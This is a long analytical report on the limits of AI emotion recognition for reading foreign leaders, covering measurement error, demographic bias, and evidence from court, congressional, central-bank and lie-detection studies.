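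All four programs predate the general-purpose models that an official would probably try today, so their exact figures are outdated. The newer models still have difficulty, with moderate results at best on parliamentary debates. Licht also found that all but one of them underestimated arousal more for men than for women. If a male and a female minister were equally agitated in the same debate, most of these models would tend to score the woman as more agitated.

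### From 203 videos to one leader

Unreliable readings are much less of a problem for Major and Tomašević's study, because it compares populist leaders as a group with others, whom they call pluralists. They used a survey of experts on political parties to select parties with differing degrees of populist rhetoric in each country, then chose five videos per leader from official YouTube channels, favouring the most viewed. They discarded 17 of the 220 videos because the software could not keep track of which face was the leader's.

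The tool, an ordinary one, classifies 66% of faces correctly on its standard benchmark. The benchmark's own estimate of human accuracy is about 65%, with no explanation of how it was measured. On the political footage, the five human coders often disagreed even about whether a face looked positive, negative or neutral, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from 30% to 70%. A majority of coders agreed on 458 of the 514 frames, and the tool matched the majority on 55% of those. The match rate was 60% where the coders and the tool all had a clear view of a face.

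Averaged over all videos, the software assigned 33% to neutral, 23% to anger, 21% to sadness, 13% to fear and 8% to happiness. Politicians may really look sad more than happy, but it seems at least as likely that the network labels the face of someone speaking forcefully into a microphone as sad or angry. Major and Tomašević warn that the model may be more sensitive to negative expressions.

Even so, negative emotions averaged higher in the populists' videos (0.616) than in the pluralists' (0.500). They were dominant in 74% of the populist videos and 46% of the others. Over 203 videos, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

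#### How a group average survives bad readings

Averaging a tool's scores over many frames reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If the tool is off by about 0.2 on each frame, too high as often as too low, the errors nearly cancel over 300 frames, and the video's average is off by only about 0.01. But if the tool scores a leader's heavy brows as anger, adding 0.1 to every frame, the average stays 0.1 too high no matter how many frames are included. That error is almost as big as the gap between populists and pluralists.

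Comparing groups also removes much of this second kind of error. Some leaders have heavy brows and others have upturned mouths, but with some twenty leaders on each side these features roughly balance out, unless populists happen to share one. They don't balance out when two individual leaders are compared, so Shinzo Abe's higher average than Natsuo Yamaguchi's might reflect differences in temper, eyebrows or the lighting in a party's studio.

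Even perfect scores would be little help in judging an individual, because the populist and pluralist groups overlap so much. Scores for single videos ranged from 0.16 to 0.96. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen populist video is more negative than a randomly chosen pluralist one about 68% of the time. An analyst who called every video above the midpoint populist would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every video populist. Judging someone's mood on one afternoon, as a diplomat might want to, is harder, because a leader's rhetoric is a lasting trait that can be judged from five videos, while the mood must be judged from one.

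The group finding also has weaknesses. The statistical test treats the 203 videos as independent, but they show at most 44 people, so many videos share the same face. The gap did not appear consistently in every country. Because the researchers picked popular videos, the result may reflect what populists' audiences like to watch. Only five of the leaders were women, so the study did not examine gender.

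An analyst could avoid the heavy-brow problem by comparing leaders with their own past scores, but five videos chosen for their popularity are too few to establish anyone's normal range. The most negative video in the sample was "Special Message from President Trump", which his channel published on 23 December 2020. The software found a negative emotion dominant in almost every frame. Without many ordinary messages from Donald Trump in the same format, an analyst cannot tell whether he was unusually upset that day or looked as he usually does when he talks to a camera.

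### Reading Trump's face on tariffs

At least one academic has tried to read a single leader's emotions. Meng (2025), in *Multimodal AI-based visualization of strategic leaders' emotional dynamics*, studied Trump's announcement that he was raising tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. The paper aims to find when a foreign government could best influence such a leader, and calls part of its method a "mind-reading simulation".

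The facial evidence consists of five stills. In one, Trump squints with his head slightly tilted, which Meng reads as confidence mixed with contempt. In another, his eyes are tightly closed and his brow is lowered, which Meng reads as anxiety or a peak of mental effort. Meng interprets a straight look with a furrowed brow as anger about to turn into policy, and suggests that pursed lips with lowered eyelids may mean Trump is preparing to compromise. Meng then scores him out of 5, with 4.5 each for tension and the desire for control, 4.0 each for anger and anxiety, and 3.5 for confidence.

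The paper attributes the tension score to stress in the prefrontal cortex and the desire for control to activity in a deeper region, although no one scanned his brain. It interprets his closed eyes as a sign of "real decision-making pressure" and a good moment to sound him out or seek concessions. It recommends that governments cushion relations before the emotional peak, avoid escalation during it, and afterwards help him present any retreat as a victory.

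Only the paper's own interpretation supports these readings. Its method section names no program for analysing the face or voice and gives no rule for turning a furrowed brow into a 4.0. It describes no independent raters and no comparison with other announcements by Trump, or with days when he announced nothing. Its one check is that peaks of expression line up with the policy language, but this only compares parts of the same event, and Meng knew how that event had ended. The paper calls the expressions micro-expressions, which psychologists define by how briefly they last, but a still picture can't show how long an expression lasted or whether closed eyes were just a blink.

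The timing of the clips is also a problem. Meng wants to use such expressions to predict a leap in policy, and interprets the furrowed brow as a sign that one is coming, but the paper states that its clips date from after the tariff announcement. It also attributes much of Trump's behaviour to mental decline and gives his age as 77, when he was 78.

The advice on handling him may be sound. Letting a proud leader claim a win is old diplomatic practice, and a reader of the transcripts could have suggested it. The precise parts are dangerous because a delegation that took them seriously might, for example, hold back an offer until the president closed his eyes.

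In the Dublin tests, AFFDEX and FACET placed one politician's angriest moment about 40 seconds apart. Meng's method gives more detail, with a score for each of five feelings, a cause for each and a matching foreign policy, but that detail does not make its readings more reliable.

### Governments' interest and documented use

The US Department of Defense has funded a more cautious version of the idea. In May 2021 its research agency, DARPA (2021), announced Computational Cultural Understanding, a programme meant to "assist negotiations and aid critical interactions". It was intended for Americans who speak only English and are dealing with someone from another culture. William Corvey, the programme's manager, wanted software that could recognise emotions, detect changes in how people were communicating and offer help in real time when a misunderstanding seemed about to happen.

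The programme followed a 36-month plan with two parts, according to the January 2025 evaluation plan from NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute. One part built components to discover a culture's social norms, recognise emotion across cultures and detect changes in norms or emotion that affect a conversation. The other combined them into a dialogue assistant. NIST writes elsewhere that the programme aimed to perform roughly as well as human interpreters, who explain cultural meaning as they translate. NIST also ran an open version of the evaluation, OpenCCU.

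DARPA's *Computational Cultural Understanding* calls current language technology inadequate for analysing communication between cultures and lists cross-cultural emotion recognition as a research topic, so DARPA evidently did not think existing tools could do this. Columbia University's *Computational Cultural Understanding*, a page on one of the participating teams, starts from evidence that cultures differ in how they define emotions and whether or how they express them. That is much closer to Barrett's position than to Ekman's, and it fits the low agreement on Chinese politicians.

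The programme also has different aims from a leader profile. An assistant that warns "your last remark may have caused offence" is helping both sides to understand each other, and the user can test the warning immediately by asking or apologising. If the warning is wrong, the user has only made an unnecessary apology. An analyst who scores a recording of a foreign minister cannot check the score this way. Success with live warnings would therefore not show that software can profile leaders, though a system built to detect offence in a negotiation could easily be used to look for weakness.

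NIST now lists the programme as completed, meaning the research has ended. This does not show that negotiators are using the result, and the programme's stated goals do not show that its systems recognised emotion any better than the tools tested in Dublin. Showing better recognition would require scores on real conversations, broken down by language and culture.

These sources document research and interest in the subject. The Pentagon paid for human analysts to study how Putin moved, DARPA funded emotion recognition for negotiators, and university researchers have run commercial tools on dozens of politicians. None of the sources describes a foreign ministry, intelligence service or political risk firm that relied on an emotion-recognition system to judge a foreign leader. The closest thing to a government trial, the vote-forecasting program built in consultation with the German Foreign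 Office, did not analyze faces or voices.

This gap in the record is only weak evidence that nobody does it. Intelligence services rarely publish their methods, and the Pentagon's reports on Putin became public only because a newspaper requested them, years after the first was written. Private firms have no comparable duty to release working papers. A consultant could run a finance minister's press conference through a general-purpose model, write "the minister appeared under strain" in a note to bondholders, and leave no record of where the phrase came from.

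## Errors by ethnicity, gender, age and language

An emotion recognition tool may describe a minister as "under strain" more because of the minister's age, skin colour or accent than because of anything that happened at the press conference. A tool has a demographic bias if its scores or error rates differ between groups of people who are making the same expression. Footage of politicians is poor evidence of such bias because the groups may be making different expressions. *Recognition of Emotional Expressions with Computer Systems* (Jennings, 2021) found that Microsoft's tool gave male and female American politicians different average scores for four emotions, but the men's and women's expressions may have differed. Better tests match people by expression, or use faces whose labels most raters agree on.

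### Where the bias comes from

Developers train facial tools on the pictures they can collect, which show some groups far more often than others. Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, examined four widely used collections, including the FER2013 photographs used to train Major and Tomašević's network. About 59% of the faces were white, 62% were men and 1% were over 54. These figures are estimates because the researchers used software to guess each person's race, sex and age. Even so, a 68-year-old prime minister is clearly older than almost everyone in the training data.

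The labels can also carry stereotypes. In the four collections combined, about 11% of the men's pictures are labelled "angry", compared with 4% of the women's. Men may scowl more in pictures that reach the internet, or raters may see anger more readily in men. Either way, a network can learn to treat a male face as partial evidence of anger. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports weak associations of the same kind in a very large collection of web images, with men linked to anger and women to happiness.

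Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, cite research in which people judged expressions more negatively when they thought the person belonged to another race. They hoped to check the labels in two training datasets for this bias, but only 4% of the pictures they sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones, too few to reveal a pattern.

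Emotion recognition tools can also misclassify anatomy, such as heavy brows, as expression. Mouth corners that droop with age resemble part of the standard face for sadness, and a still image can't show that the droop is permanent. Training data may not reflect a country's norms of expression. If officials there seldom smile in public, a tool trained on people who smile for the camera may score ordinary formality as displeasure.

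Men's voices are usually lower than women's, so a voice tool that treats high pitch as a sign of agitation has to allow for the speaker's sex. In Mandarin and other tonal languages, pitch also distinguishes words, so a tool trained on English may mistake some changes in pitch for emotion.

Accent matters most when the tool transcribes speech and infers emotion from the words. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reviews earlier research in which transcription software made more errors with non-native accents than with American and Canadian English. It also cites research in which one Meta model did worse on Chinese and Korean than on other languages. A foreign minister who speaks accented English at a summit may get a wrong emotion score because the software transcribed a word incorrectly.

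### The basketball portraits

The best-known test of racial bias is *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), by the business-school researcher Lauren Rhue. Rhue ran 400 official portraits of NBA basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The portraits were well suited to this because the players were men of similar age and build who wore similar clothes and looked into the camera.

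On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous. These averages could mean that white players smiled more, so Rhue also compared players whose smiles matched. Black players still got more negative scores.

In The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue gives the example of Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ gave them similar smile scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated Collison's expression as 27% angry and Hayward's as 0.13% angry.

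Face++ scored Black players as angrier however much they smiled, while Microsoft's service showed a racial gap when a player's expression was ambiguous, which disappeared as the smile widened. The second pattern is arguably more troublesome for diplomacy. Leaders seldom smile broadly during speeches, so their expressions are ambiguous in most frames, but a ministry that tested the product on smiling official portraits might see no bias.

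Rhue's test is limited to young male athletes in posed portraits, and both products are now eight years old. The smile scores in the example came from Face++ itself, and the comparison shows that scores were unequal but not exactly what the right score would be.

### Western and East Asian faces

In *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, Li, Yeh and Huang (2023) tested FaceReader and DeepFace, a free program, on labelled photographs of posed expressions. Two collections showed white Europeans and two showed Taiwanese people. They kept only photographs on which at least 90% of human raters agreed, so every face was easy for people to read. They switched FaceReader to its East Asian setting for the Taiwanese faces.

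The table gives the percentage of faces each program labelled correctly, first for the Western photographs and then for the East Asian ones.

| Expression | FaceReader | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 100 → 96 | 100 → 89 |
| Surprised | 100 → 93 | 68 → 65 |
| Angry | 98 → 65 | 86 → 62 |
| Sad | 100 → 59 | 79 → 48 |
| All four | 100 → 89 | 87 → 77 |

Both programs did worse on the East Asian faces, and the drop was largest for anger and sadness, which matter more to a negotiator than happiness does. The figures for these two emotions are rough because they rest on only 34 angry and 46 sad East Asian faces. FaceReader's East Asian setting evidently did not close the gap. Li and colleagues conclude that happiness scores are accurate enough to compare across races, which is fair for FaceReader, but DeepFace missed about one in nine happy East Asian faces and no happy Western ones.

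Part of the accuracy gap between East and West is due to age, because only the Taiwanese collections included older adults. FaceReader labelled 92% of the younger Taiwanese faces correctly and 77% of the older ones, while DeepFace labelled 80% and 61% correctly. Counting only the younger faces shrinks the gap from about 11 points to 7 or 8 for both programs. FaceReader recognised 3 of 12 angry faces among the older adults, compared with 19 of 22 among the younger. Twelve faces is a very small sample, but many heads of government are closer in age to the older group.

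FaceReader was right about 93% of the faces in the Taiwanese collection of professional performers and 78% of those in the other collection, which had more older people. This gap is larger than the one between East and West, so an accuracy figure for "East Asian faces" also depends a good deal on whose faces are tested.

Neither program was more accurate for one sex than the other. Li and colleagues use this to argue that bone structure does not explain the racial gap. White faces tend to have more pronounced features than Asian faces, and men's faces more than women's, so if pronounced features made expressions easier to recognise, the programs should have done better on men. This rules out one anatomical explanation, but faces differ in other ways. The researchers think it more likely that the programs were trained on too few East Asian faces, much as people are better at reading the expressions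 of their own cultural group.

### Newer facial tests

In 2025 Hosseini and colleagues trained seven kinds of neural network on their four collections and measured how much each network's results differed between groups. They combined four measures, such as whether the network finds the same share of sad faces in each group, into a score from 0 (no bias) to 100. All seven networks had the largest gaps by race and the smallest by age. Among the five general-purpose designs, the most accurate had the highest bias score, 19.0, and a slightly less accurate one had the lowest, 14.6. A buyer who compares only average accuracy could therefore pick a more biased product.

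Nearly 99% of the people in these collections were between 16 and 53, so the test mostly compares people in their twenties with people in their forties. The small gaps by age seem to contradict Li and colleagues, but they provide little evidence about errors for a leader of 70.

Khan and Stinson checked the expressions on faces that software had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted. They ran two models on FairFace, a set of photographs with fairly balanced numbers for seven racial groups, and sampled the results. Among white people, 23% of the sampled faces with these labels were smiling and 33% were neutral, so 56% showed no negative expression. The equivalent totals were 84% for Black people, 83% for East Asians and 89% for Indians. For smiles alone, the differences between white people and Latino or Middle Eastern people were small enough to be due to chance.

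These figures are shares of flags that were wrong, which depend on how often the emotion occurs as well as on the tool. In the invented speech described earlier, where 2% of frames showed anger, 86% of the tool's flags were wrong. If 10% had shown anger, 53% would have been wrong. The gap Khan and Stinson found could therefore arise without bias if the white people in FairFace looked angry or sad about five times as often as the others. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one might account for part of the gap. The audit is recent, but the two models it tested date from 2021 and 2022.

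General-purpose models appear less biased on posed photographs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the expressions of 43 actors with no significant difference in accuracy by race or sex. Posed expressions are easier to label, though, and racial gaps persist in related tasks. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini was 90% accurate on average at judging whether two photographs showed the same person, but only 80% accurate for Asian women. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) reports that most of the models tested attributed negative personality traits more readily to men and to people with darker skin. Neither result concerns emotion, but the same associations may affect a model's judgement of whether a leader looks hostile.

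### Newer speech tests

Evidence on voices is more mixed, and some of it contradicts expectations. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites research in which emotion recognition worked better for women's voices than for men's.

Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, found no significant gap by age or language. They asked 12 Danish teenagers and 12 Danes aged 55 to 82 to say "It is time to get ready" in a happy, sad, angry or calm voice, in both Danish and English. A model trained on English podcasts rated each recording for valence and arousal, and the researchers measured the distance between those ratings and the intended emotion. With 12 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. The speakers were also acting, which makes the test easier.

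*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of five speech models that take instructions in ordinary language. The test used acted dialogue in English, with matching versions in Japanese and German, and seven possible labels. The next table shows the percentage of clips that three of the models labelled correctly from sound alone.

| Model | English | German | Japanese |
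|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 55 | 38 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 49 | 45 | 40 |
| Voxtral Mini | 39 | 46 | 49 |

Four of the five models did best in English and worst in Japanese, sometimes by a wide margin. The fifth, Voxtral Mini, did the opposite. A ministry therefore can't assume that every tool favours English, and would have to test its chosen tool in the language it plans to analyse. The Japanese and German clips kept the emotion labels of the English originals, so some of the recorded errors may come from lines that the Japanese or German speaker delivered with a different emotion.

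The gap in accuracy between men and women also varied by model and language. When GPT-4o mini Audio received a transcript with the audio, its accuracy in German rose from 45% to 51%, but the gap doubled from about 3 percentage points to 6. For Voxtral Mini in German, adding the transcript removed a 4-point gap. Pang and colleagues report only the size of these gaps, so it is unclear whether the models were more accurate for men or for women.

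Pang and colleagues then tried to reduce gender bias in one model, Qwen2-Audio, by penalising it during training for the largest gap between men and women in any language. Across the three languages, accuracy rose from 33% to 54%, and an average of four measures of the gap fell from 5.5 points to 4.3. But in German, with sound alone, the accuracy gap between men and women grew from 3 points to 9. Stronger fixed penalties cut the overall gap to 2.5 points, but accuracy was then only 29%. A vendor's claim of fairness therefore means little without an accuracy figure, because a tool can treat two groups equally by performing badly for both.

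Later tests used different faces and measures from Rhue's, so it is hard to say how far the gaps have narrowed since 2018. The best general-purpose models seem to have closed most of the gap on posed photographs. The 2025 results still show large differences for less standard faces, though the software tested was somewhat older. In speech, the gap between languages remained large in 2026.

### Two leaders with the same demeanour

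Unequal error rates can distort a comparison between two leaders. In an invented example, the leaders of two neighbouring countries each give a speech about a disputed river, and both keep a neutral expression throughout. An analyst samples 1,000 frames of each speech. The tool wrongly reports anger in 5% of the first leader's frames and 15% of the second's, which is 50 frames and 150 frames. A briefing might then say that the second leader was three times as hostile, although the whole difference comes from the tool's errors.

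Now suppose that the first leader is angry in 100 of the 1,000 frames. The tool correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, or 45, for a total of 125. The second leader, who is still calm, gets 150, so the tool scores the calm leader as angrier than the angry one. The first leader would have to be angry for about 13% of the speech to match the second leader's score.

More footage won't remove this error, just as it won't remove the error caused by a leader's heavy brows. The analyst wouldn't notice anything odd in the output, because each chart looks plausible on its own. A reader who already expects the second country to be hostile will find the result convincing.

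The problem is worse in comparisons between countries than within one. If two politicians of similar age and background speak the same language to the same broadcaster's cameras, the tool's errors are likely to be similar and will largely cancel out. When the politicians come from different countries, everything that affects the errors tends to change at once, including the faces, the language, the norms for official speech and the studio lighting, so an analyst cannot separate a country's mood from the tool's errors for that country. Major and Tomašević partly avoided this by including leaders with different degrees of populism from each country. A risk firm that ranked 15 governments by the anger in their leaders' faces would not have this safeguard.

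Officials may also test a tool on people unlike those they will use it on. If staff in a European ministry try it on themselves and their own ministers, they will see its error rate for faces much like those in the training data. They may then use it in talks with a delegation for which the error rate is three times as high.

### Comparing leaders with their own past

The obvious remedy is to calibrate against a leader's own usual scores, as suggested earlier. If the system flags anger in 15% of frames in both the second leader's ordinary speeches and today's speech, the analyst can conclude that nothing has changed.

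Calibration still doesn't make two leaders' scores comparable. If both leaders are angry for a tenth of a speech, and the tool finds 80% of the first leader's angry frames but only 65% of the second's, the first leader's score rises from 5% to 12.5% and the second's from 15% to 20%. They were equally angry, but the first leader's score rose by 7.5 points and the second's by only 5, so the calibrated comparison understates the second leader's hostility, whereas the uncalibrated one exaggerated it. If the tool recognises hardly any of a leader's angry faces, as FaceReader did with the older Taiwanese faces, calibration can't recover the anger it misses.

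The method also assumes that the tool's errors stay the same from one recording to the next. They may change if the leader squints outdoors, grows a beard, switches from Mandarin to English or gets older. They will probably change if the vendor updates the model, in which case the analyst has to run all the old footage through the new version. A baseline from prepared television addresses will also make almost any hostile press conference look like a change of mood.

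An analyst needs footage from many separate occasions to learn how much a leader's score varies on ordinary days. Three hundred neutral frames would put an error rate of 15% within about four percentage points either way if each frame were an independent observation. Frames from one speech aren't independent, because they share the same lighting, topic and mood. If the score normally ranges from 10% to 20%, a reading of 19% is not unusual. New leaders are often the ones a ministry most wants to understand, but there may be no usable baseline for a leader who took office last month.

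None of these researchers calibrated a tool to one person and checked whether its readings improved. Li and colleagues come closest, advising that a tool be validated on a small subset of the faces of interest before anyone relies on it. For a foreign minister, that would mean having people who know the country label a few hundred moments from different occasions, without seeing the tool's output, and then counting the tool's false flags and misses. The analyst would then have the two error rates assumed in the invented example. These rates would still measure the tool's agreement with observers, and a leader who has learned to look calm when angry would fool both the tool and the observers.

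## Whether emotion readings improve a forecast of what a government will do

Calibration can at best tell an analyst that a leader looks or sounds angrier than usual. A ministry or risk firm wants to know what the government will do next, such as whether it will attack, sign a treaty or stop paying its debts. The analyst can infer this from a recording only if it shows how the leader really looked or sounded, the expression reflects a feeling, the feeling reveals what the leader intends, the leader acts on that intention, and the state carries out the decision.

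### Where the inference can fail

Governments produce much of the footage that foreign analysts study. An official channel can cut a pause or pick the calmest take, and on foreign broadcasts an interpreter's voice may cover the speaker's. Even the US Federal Reserve's press conferences, which follow the same format each time, are awkward to analyse on video because the cameras move and change angle. For that reason, *The Voice of Monetary Policy* (Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera, 2023) analysed only the sound.

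Forgery is a further risk. In March 2022 hackers posted a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender on a Ukrainian news site. Viewers quickly recognised it as a fake, but AI video has improved a great deal since. A forger could also slightly flatten the voice in a genuine speech, which would change the emotion scores but not the words, so comparing the video with a transcript would not reveal the change. Without faking anything, a press office that knew which tool a rival ministry used could run several takes through that tool and release the one that scored calmest.

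Leaders also control what their faces and voices show. In experiments that Wong cites, anger tended to win concessions in one-off bargaining but could backfire when the same people met repeatedly. A diplomat in long talks therefore has a reason to hide anger that they might show if they expected to meet the other side only once.

Even an accurate emotion reading can lead to a wrong forecast. A minister may be furious because the prime minister has just ordered them to accept a fishing clause, and an analyst who mistook that anger for resolve would predict a walkout when the government was about to sign.

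Leaders rarely decide alone. Balakrishnan and colleagues include advisers and dissenters, as well as heads of state, among the people whose choices make events hard to forecast. They also mention the Tunisian fruit seller who triggered the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire, which no one could have foreseen from a president's face. States also do not always do what their leaders decide. On 27 October 1962, the day Robert Kennedy made his nervous appeal to Dobrynin, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval.

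A rough calculation suggests that a leader's facial expressions are only weakly related to what the state does. The average correlation between expressions and reported feelings was 0.30 in Durán and Fernández-Dols's review. Suppose, generously, that feelings correlate at 0.7 with intentions, intentions at 0.7 with decisions, and decisions at 0.7 with the state's actions. If each step depends only on the one before it, the correlation between the leader's expression and the state's action is about 0.10. When a leader looked angrier than average, the state would act with more hostility than average about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

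Supporters of emotion recognition can reply that if a raised voice regularly comes before a refusal, an analyst can use the pattern without knowing what the speaker felt. The best evidence for such patterns comes from studies of American judges and legislators.

### Vocal pitch and votes

Agitation raises the pitch of the voice, usually without the speaker noticing. *Emotional Arousal Predicts Voting on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Dietrich, Enos and Sen, 2018) used this to forecast rulings from oral argument, where the justices question lawyers for both sides weeks or months before the Court announces its decision. The researchers measured each justice's pitch against that justice's average in recordings of 1,773 cases from 1982 to 2014, then compared the pitch of the questions to one side with the pitch of the questions to the other.

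Justices spoke at a higher pitch when they questioned the side they would vote against. When a justice used the same pitch with both sides, the chance of a vote for the petitioner, the party that brought the case, was 55%. When the pitch was one standard deviation higher with the petitioner, the chance fell by 7 percentage points. The link remained after the researchers allowed for ideology, the number of questions, outside briefs for each side, and pleasant and unpleasant words. Pitch alone predicted votes better than counts of those words did.

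This is good evidence that a voice can carry information about a later decision that a transcript leaves out. But pitch adds little to a forecast. It predicted 57.50% of votes correctly, compared with 54.92% for a rule that always predicts a vote for the petitioner, or one more correct vote in every 39. Adding ideology, briefs and the other factors raised accuracy to about 64%.

The researchers also correctly predicted 66.55% of case outcomes from pitch alone. A well-known algorithm that uses 95 variables got 64.76% right for the years 1998 to 2012, a difference small enough to be chance. Petitioners win well over half of the Court's cases, so always predicting a petitioner win would also do fairly well. This makes the result less impressive than it sounds beside the one for single votes.

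*Pitch Perfect* (Dietrich, Hayes and O'Brien, 2019) applied a similar method to 74,158 speeches in the US House of Representatives. When members mentioned women, congresswomen's pitch rose on average 0.09 standard deviations above their usual level, and congressmen's rose 0.02. Women's interest groups also gave higher ratings to the voting records of the 25 congresswomen whose pitch rose most than to those of the 25 whose pitch rose least.

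A shift of 0.09 is detectable across thousands of speeches but hardly at all in one. If pitch follows a bell curve, a speech in which a congresswoman mentions women will be higher-pitched than one of her other speeches about 52.5% of the time. The study also found that on days when many women spoke intensely about women, men voted with female colleagues more often than their past record predicted. On days with few such speeches there was no gain. The researchers do not claim that the speeches caused the votes.

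#### What carries over to foreign leaders

Both teams compared a physical measurement with each speaker's own norm, and neither used a program to identify emotions. An analyst could do the same with a finance minister's press conferences, and the result would be easier to defend than a score for "anger".

But forecasting was far easier in this setting than it is in diplomacy. A justice chooses between two answers to a known question, and the researchers had 32 years of votes to learn from. Each justice questioned both sides in the same room on the same day, which cancels out the effect of a cold or a bad microphone. The researchers also measured the voice of the person who cast the vote. A president who gives a speech about a border has many options, including doing nothing, and other people help choose among them. Justices also had little reason to think that anyone was measuring their pitch,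 whereas a foreign minister who has heard of such research can prepare for it.

### Central bankers and the markets

Heads of central banks resemble ministers more closely, since they speak for an institution to a worldwide audience that studies their words closely. Gorodnichenko and his co-authors analysed 692 answers that three Federal Reserve chairs gave at 36 press conferences between 2011 and 2019. They trained a neural network on recordings of actors, used it to label each answer positive, negative or neutral, and combined the labels into one tone score per conference.

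Allowing for the Fed's actions and the sentiment of its words, a tone one standard deviation more positive went with a rise of about 0.75% in the S&P 500 share index, comparable to the effect of a typical surprise in the Fed's signals about future interest rates. The rise built up over several days and was not significant on the day itself. Within the day, a positive answer moved prices by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Government bonds showed no significant response.

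These estimates are shaky because they rest on 36 conferences and the network learned emotion from only 26 actors. It was 84% accurate on other recordings of the same actors. The scores may also partly reflect how each chair normally sounds. Ben Bernanke averaged 0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Jerome Powell averaged −0.30. But the effect on share prices remained when the researchers compared each chair only with himself or herself, which partly addresses this concern.

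*Beyond Words* (Ongena, Anastasiou and colleagues, 2025) also links a more positive voice from the Fed chair to a lower risk of a crash in US bank shares. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported on a Giessen University study that found a frown from Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, could move markets.

The direction of the effect is less settled for bonds. *The voice of monetary policy* (Ciganovic, Ragusa and Sanna) found that a more positive tone at the European Central Bank lowered short-term yields, the returns investors demand for lending. *Emotion in euro area monetary policy communication and bond yields* (Kanelis and Siklos, 2025) found that positive signals from Mario Draghi, Lagarde's predecessor, raised German, French and Spanish yields, while negative ones raised Italian yields. The two papers measure different things, since the second combines voice with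 words, but a trader who relied on one finding could lose money if the other held.

All this evidence is about how listeners react. The Fed study tests whether investors respond to the chair's tone, which was only weakly related to the Fed's actual policy surprises. The best hint that tone might also predict policy is that the Fed's own tweets leaned further towards loose monetary policy in the days after a positive-sounding conference. Ciganovic and colleagues think a confident tone makes investors accept lower returns for taking risks without giving them new information about the economy.

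Emotion-recognition systems learn to imitate what observers hear, and investors are observers too, so a tool might help a risk firm's client guess how investors will react to a finance minister's press conference. Predicting whether the minister will default is a different task, for which written statements are a strong alternative source of evidence. *From Tone to Trajectory* (Feldkircher, Kardos and Nielbo, 2026) tracked how sentiment rises and falls over the course of statements by the Fed and the European Central Bank. The shape of that curve predicted the banks' interest-rate decisions better than word lists alone did. A biometric reading would have to improve on this text-only analysis to be worth using.

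### Lies and hostile intent

Diplomats often need to judge whether someone is lying. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying or telling the truth. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, and professionals such as police officers did no better than anyone else. Most of the lies were told in laboratories with little at stake, and a diplomat who has known a counterpart for years has more to go on.

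AI has not clearly solved the problem of detecting lies. In 2025 David Markowitz and Timothy Levine published experiments in which AI models judged whether people in recordings were lying. In one setting the models correctly classified about 86% of lies but only about 20% of truths, because they labelled most speakers as liars.

The largest attempt to read intent from behaviour was the US airport programme that Marda and Jakubowska criticised, in which officers picked out passengers for further checks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2013 that the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007. Individual officers referred between 0 and 26 passengers per 160 hours worked, which suggests that they applied the signs inconsistently. A Department of Homeland Security study had found that officers picked out high-risk travellers more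 often than random selection did, but the auditors faulted its methods.

The European Union paid about €4.5 million for an automated lie detector for border checks, iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019 with trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered an animated border guard's questions on a webcam, and software scored their small facial movements for signs of lying. In an early test on about 30 people, it was right roughly three times out of four. A reporter for The Intercept answered its 16 questions truthfully at the Hungarian border, and the software judged four of the answers false.

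Even a reliable accuracy rate of 75% would not have been enough. If one traveller in 1,000 lies, software that correctly classifies 75% of both liars and honest people will flag about 250 of every 1,000 travellers, and at most one of them will be lying. Border guards can search a suitcase and find out that the software was wrong, but a ministry that wrongly concludes a president is bluffing has no comparable way to check.

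### How well leaders read each other

The political scientists Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2012 that leaders treat what they sense in a meeting as evidence of the other side's sincerity. One of their cases is Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, who met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but that "here was a man who could be relied upon". Six months later, German troops occupied Prague.

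Software might also have reported the hardness in Hitler's face, but Chamberlain noticed it himself and discounted it, so a more accurate reading would not have helped him. Hall and Yarhi-Milo's other case is Ronald Reagan, who came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev after meeting him, with much better results. Two cases can show that impressions influence leaders, but not how often those impressions are right.

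Books on cross-cultural communication often repeat a story about a meeting in Geneva in January 1991, days before the Gulf War, at which James Baker calmly told the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that the United States would attack unless Iraq left Kuwait. Saddam Hussein's half-brother, who was in the room, supposedly told Baghdad that the Americans would not attack because Baker was not angry. The story is plausible, but it is second-hand and Saddam had other reasons to stay in Kuwait, so it is poor evidence that Baker's calm caused a misjudgement. Baker claimed to have lost his composure only once in fourteen years of public service, and anyone who knew this would not have treated his calm as a sign of what the United States would do.

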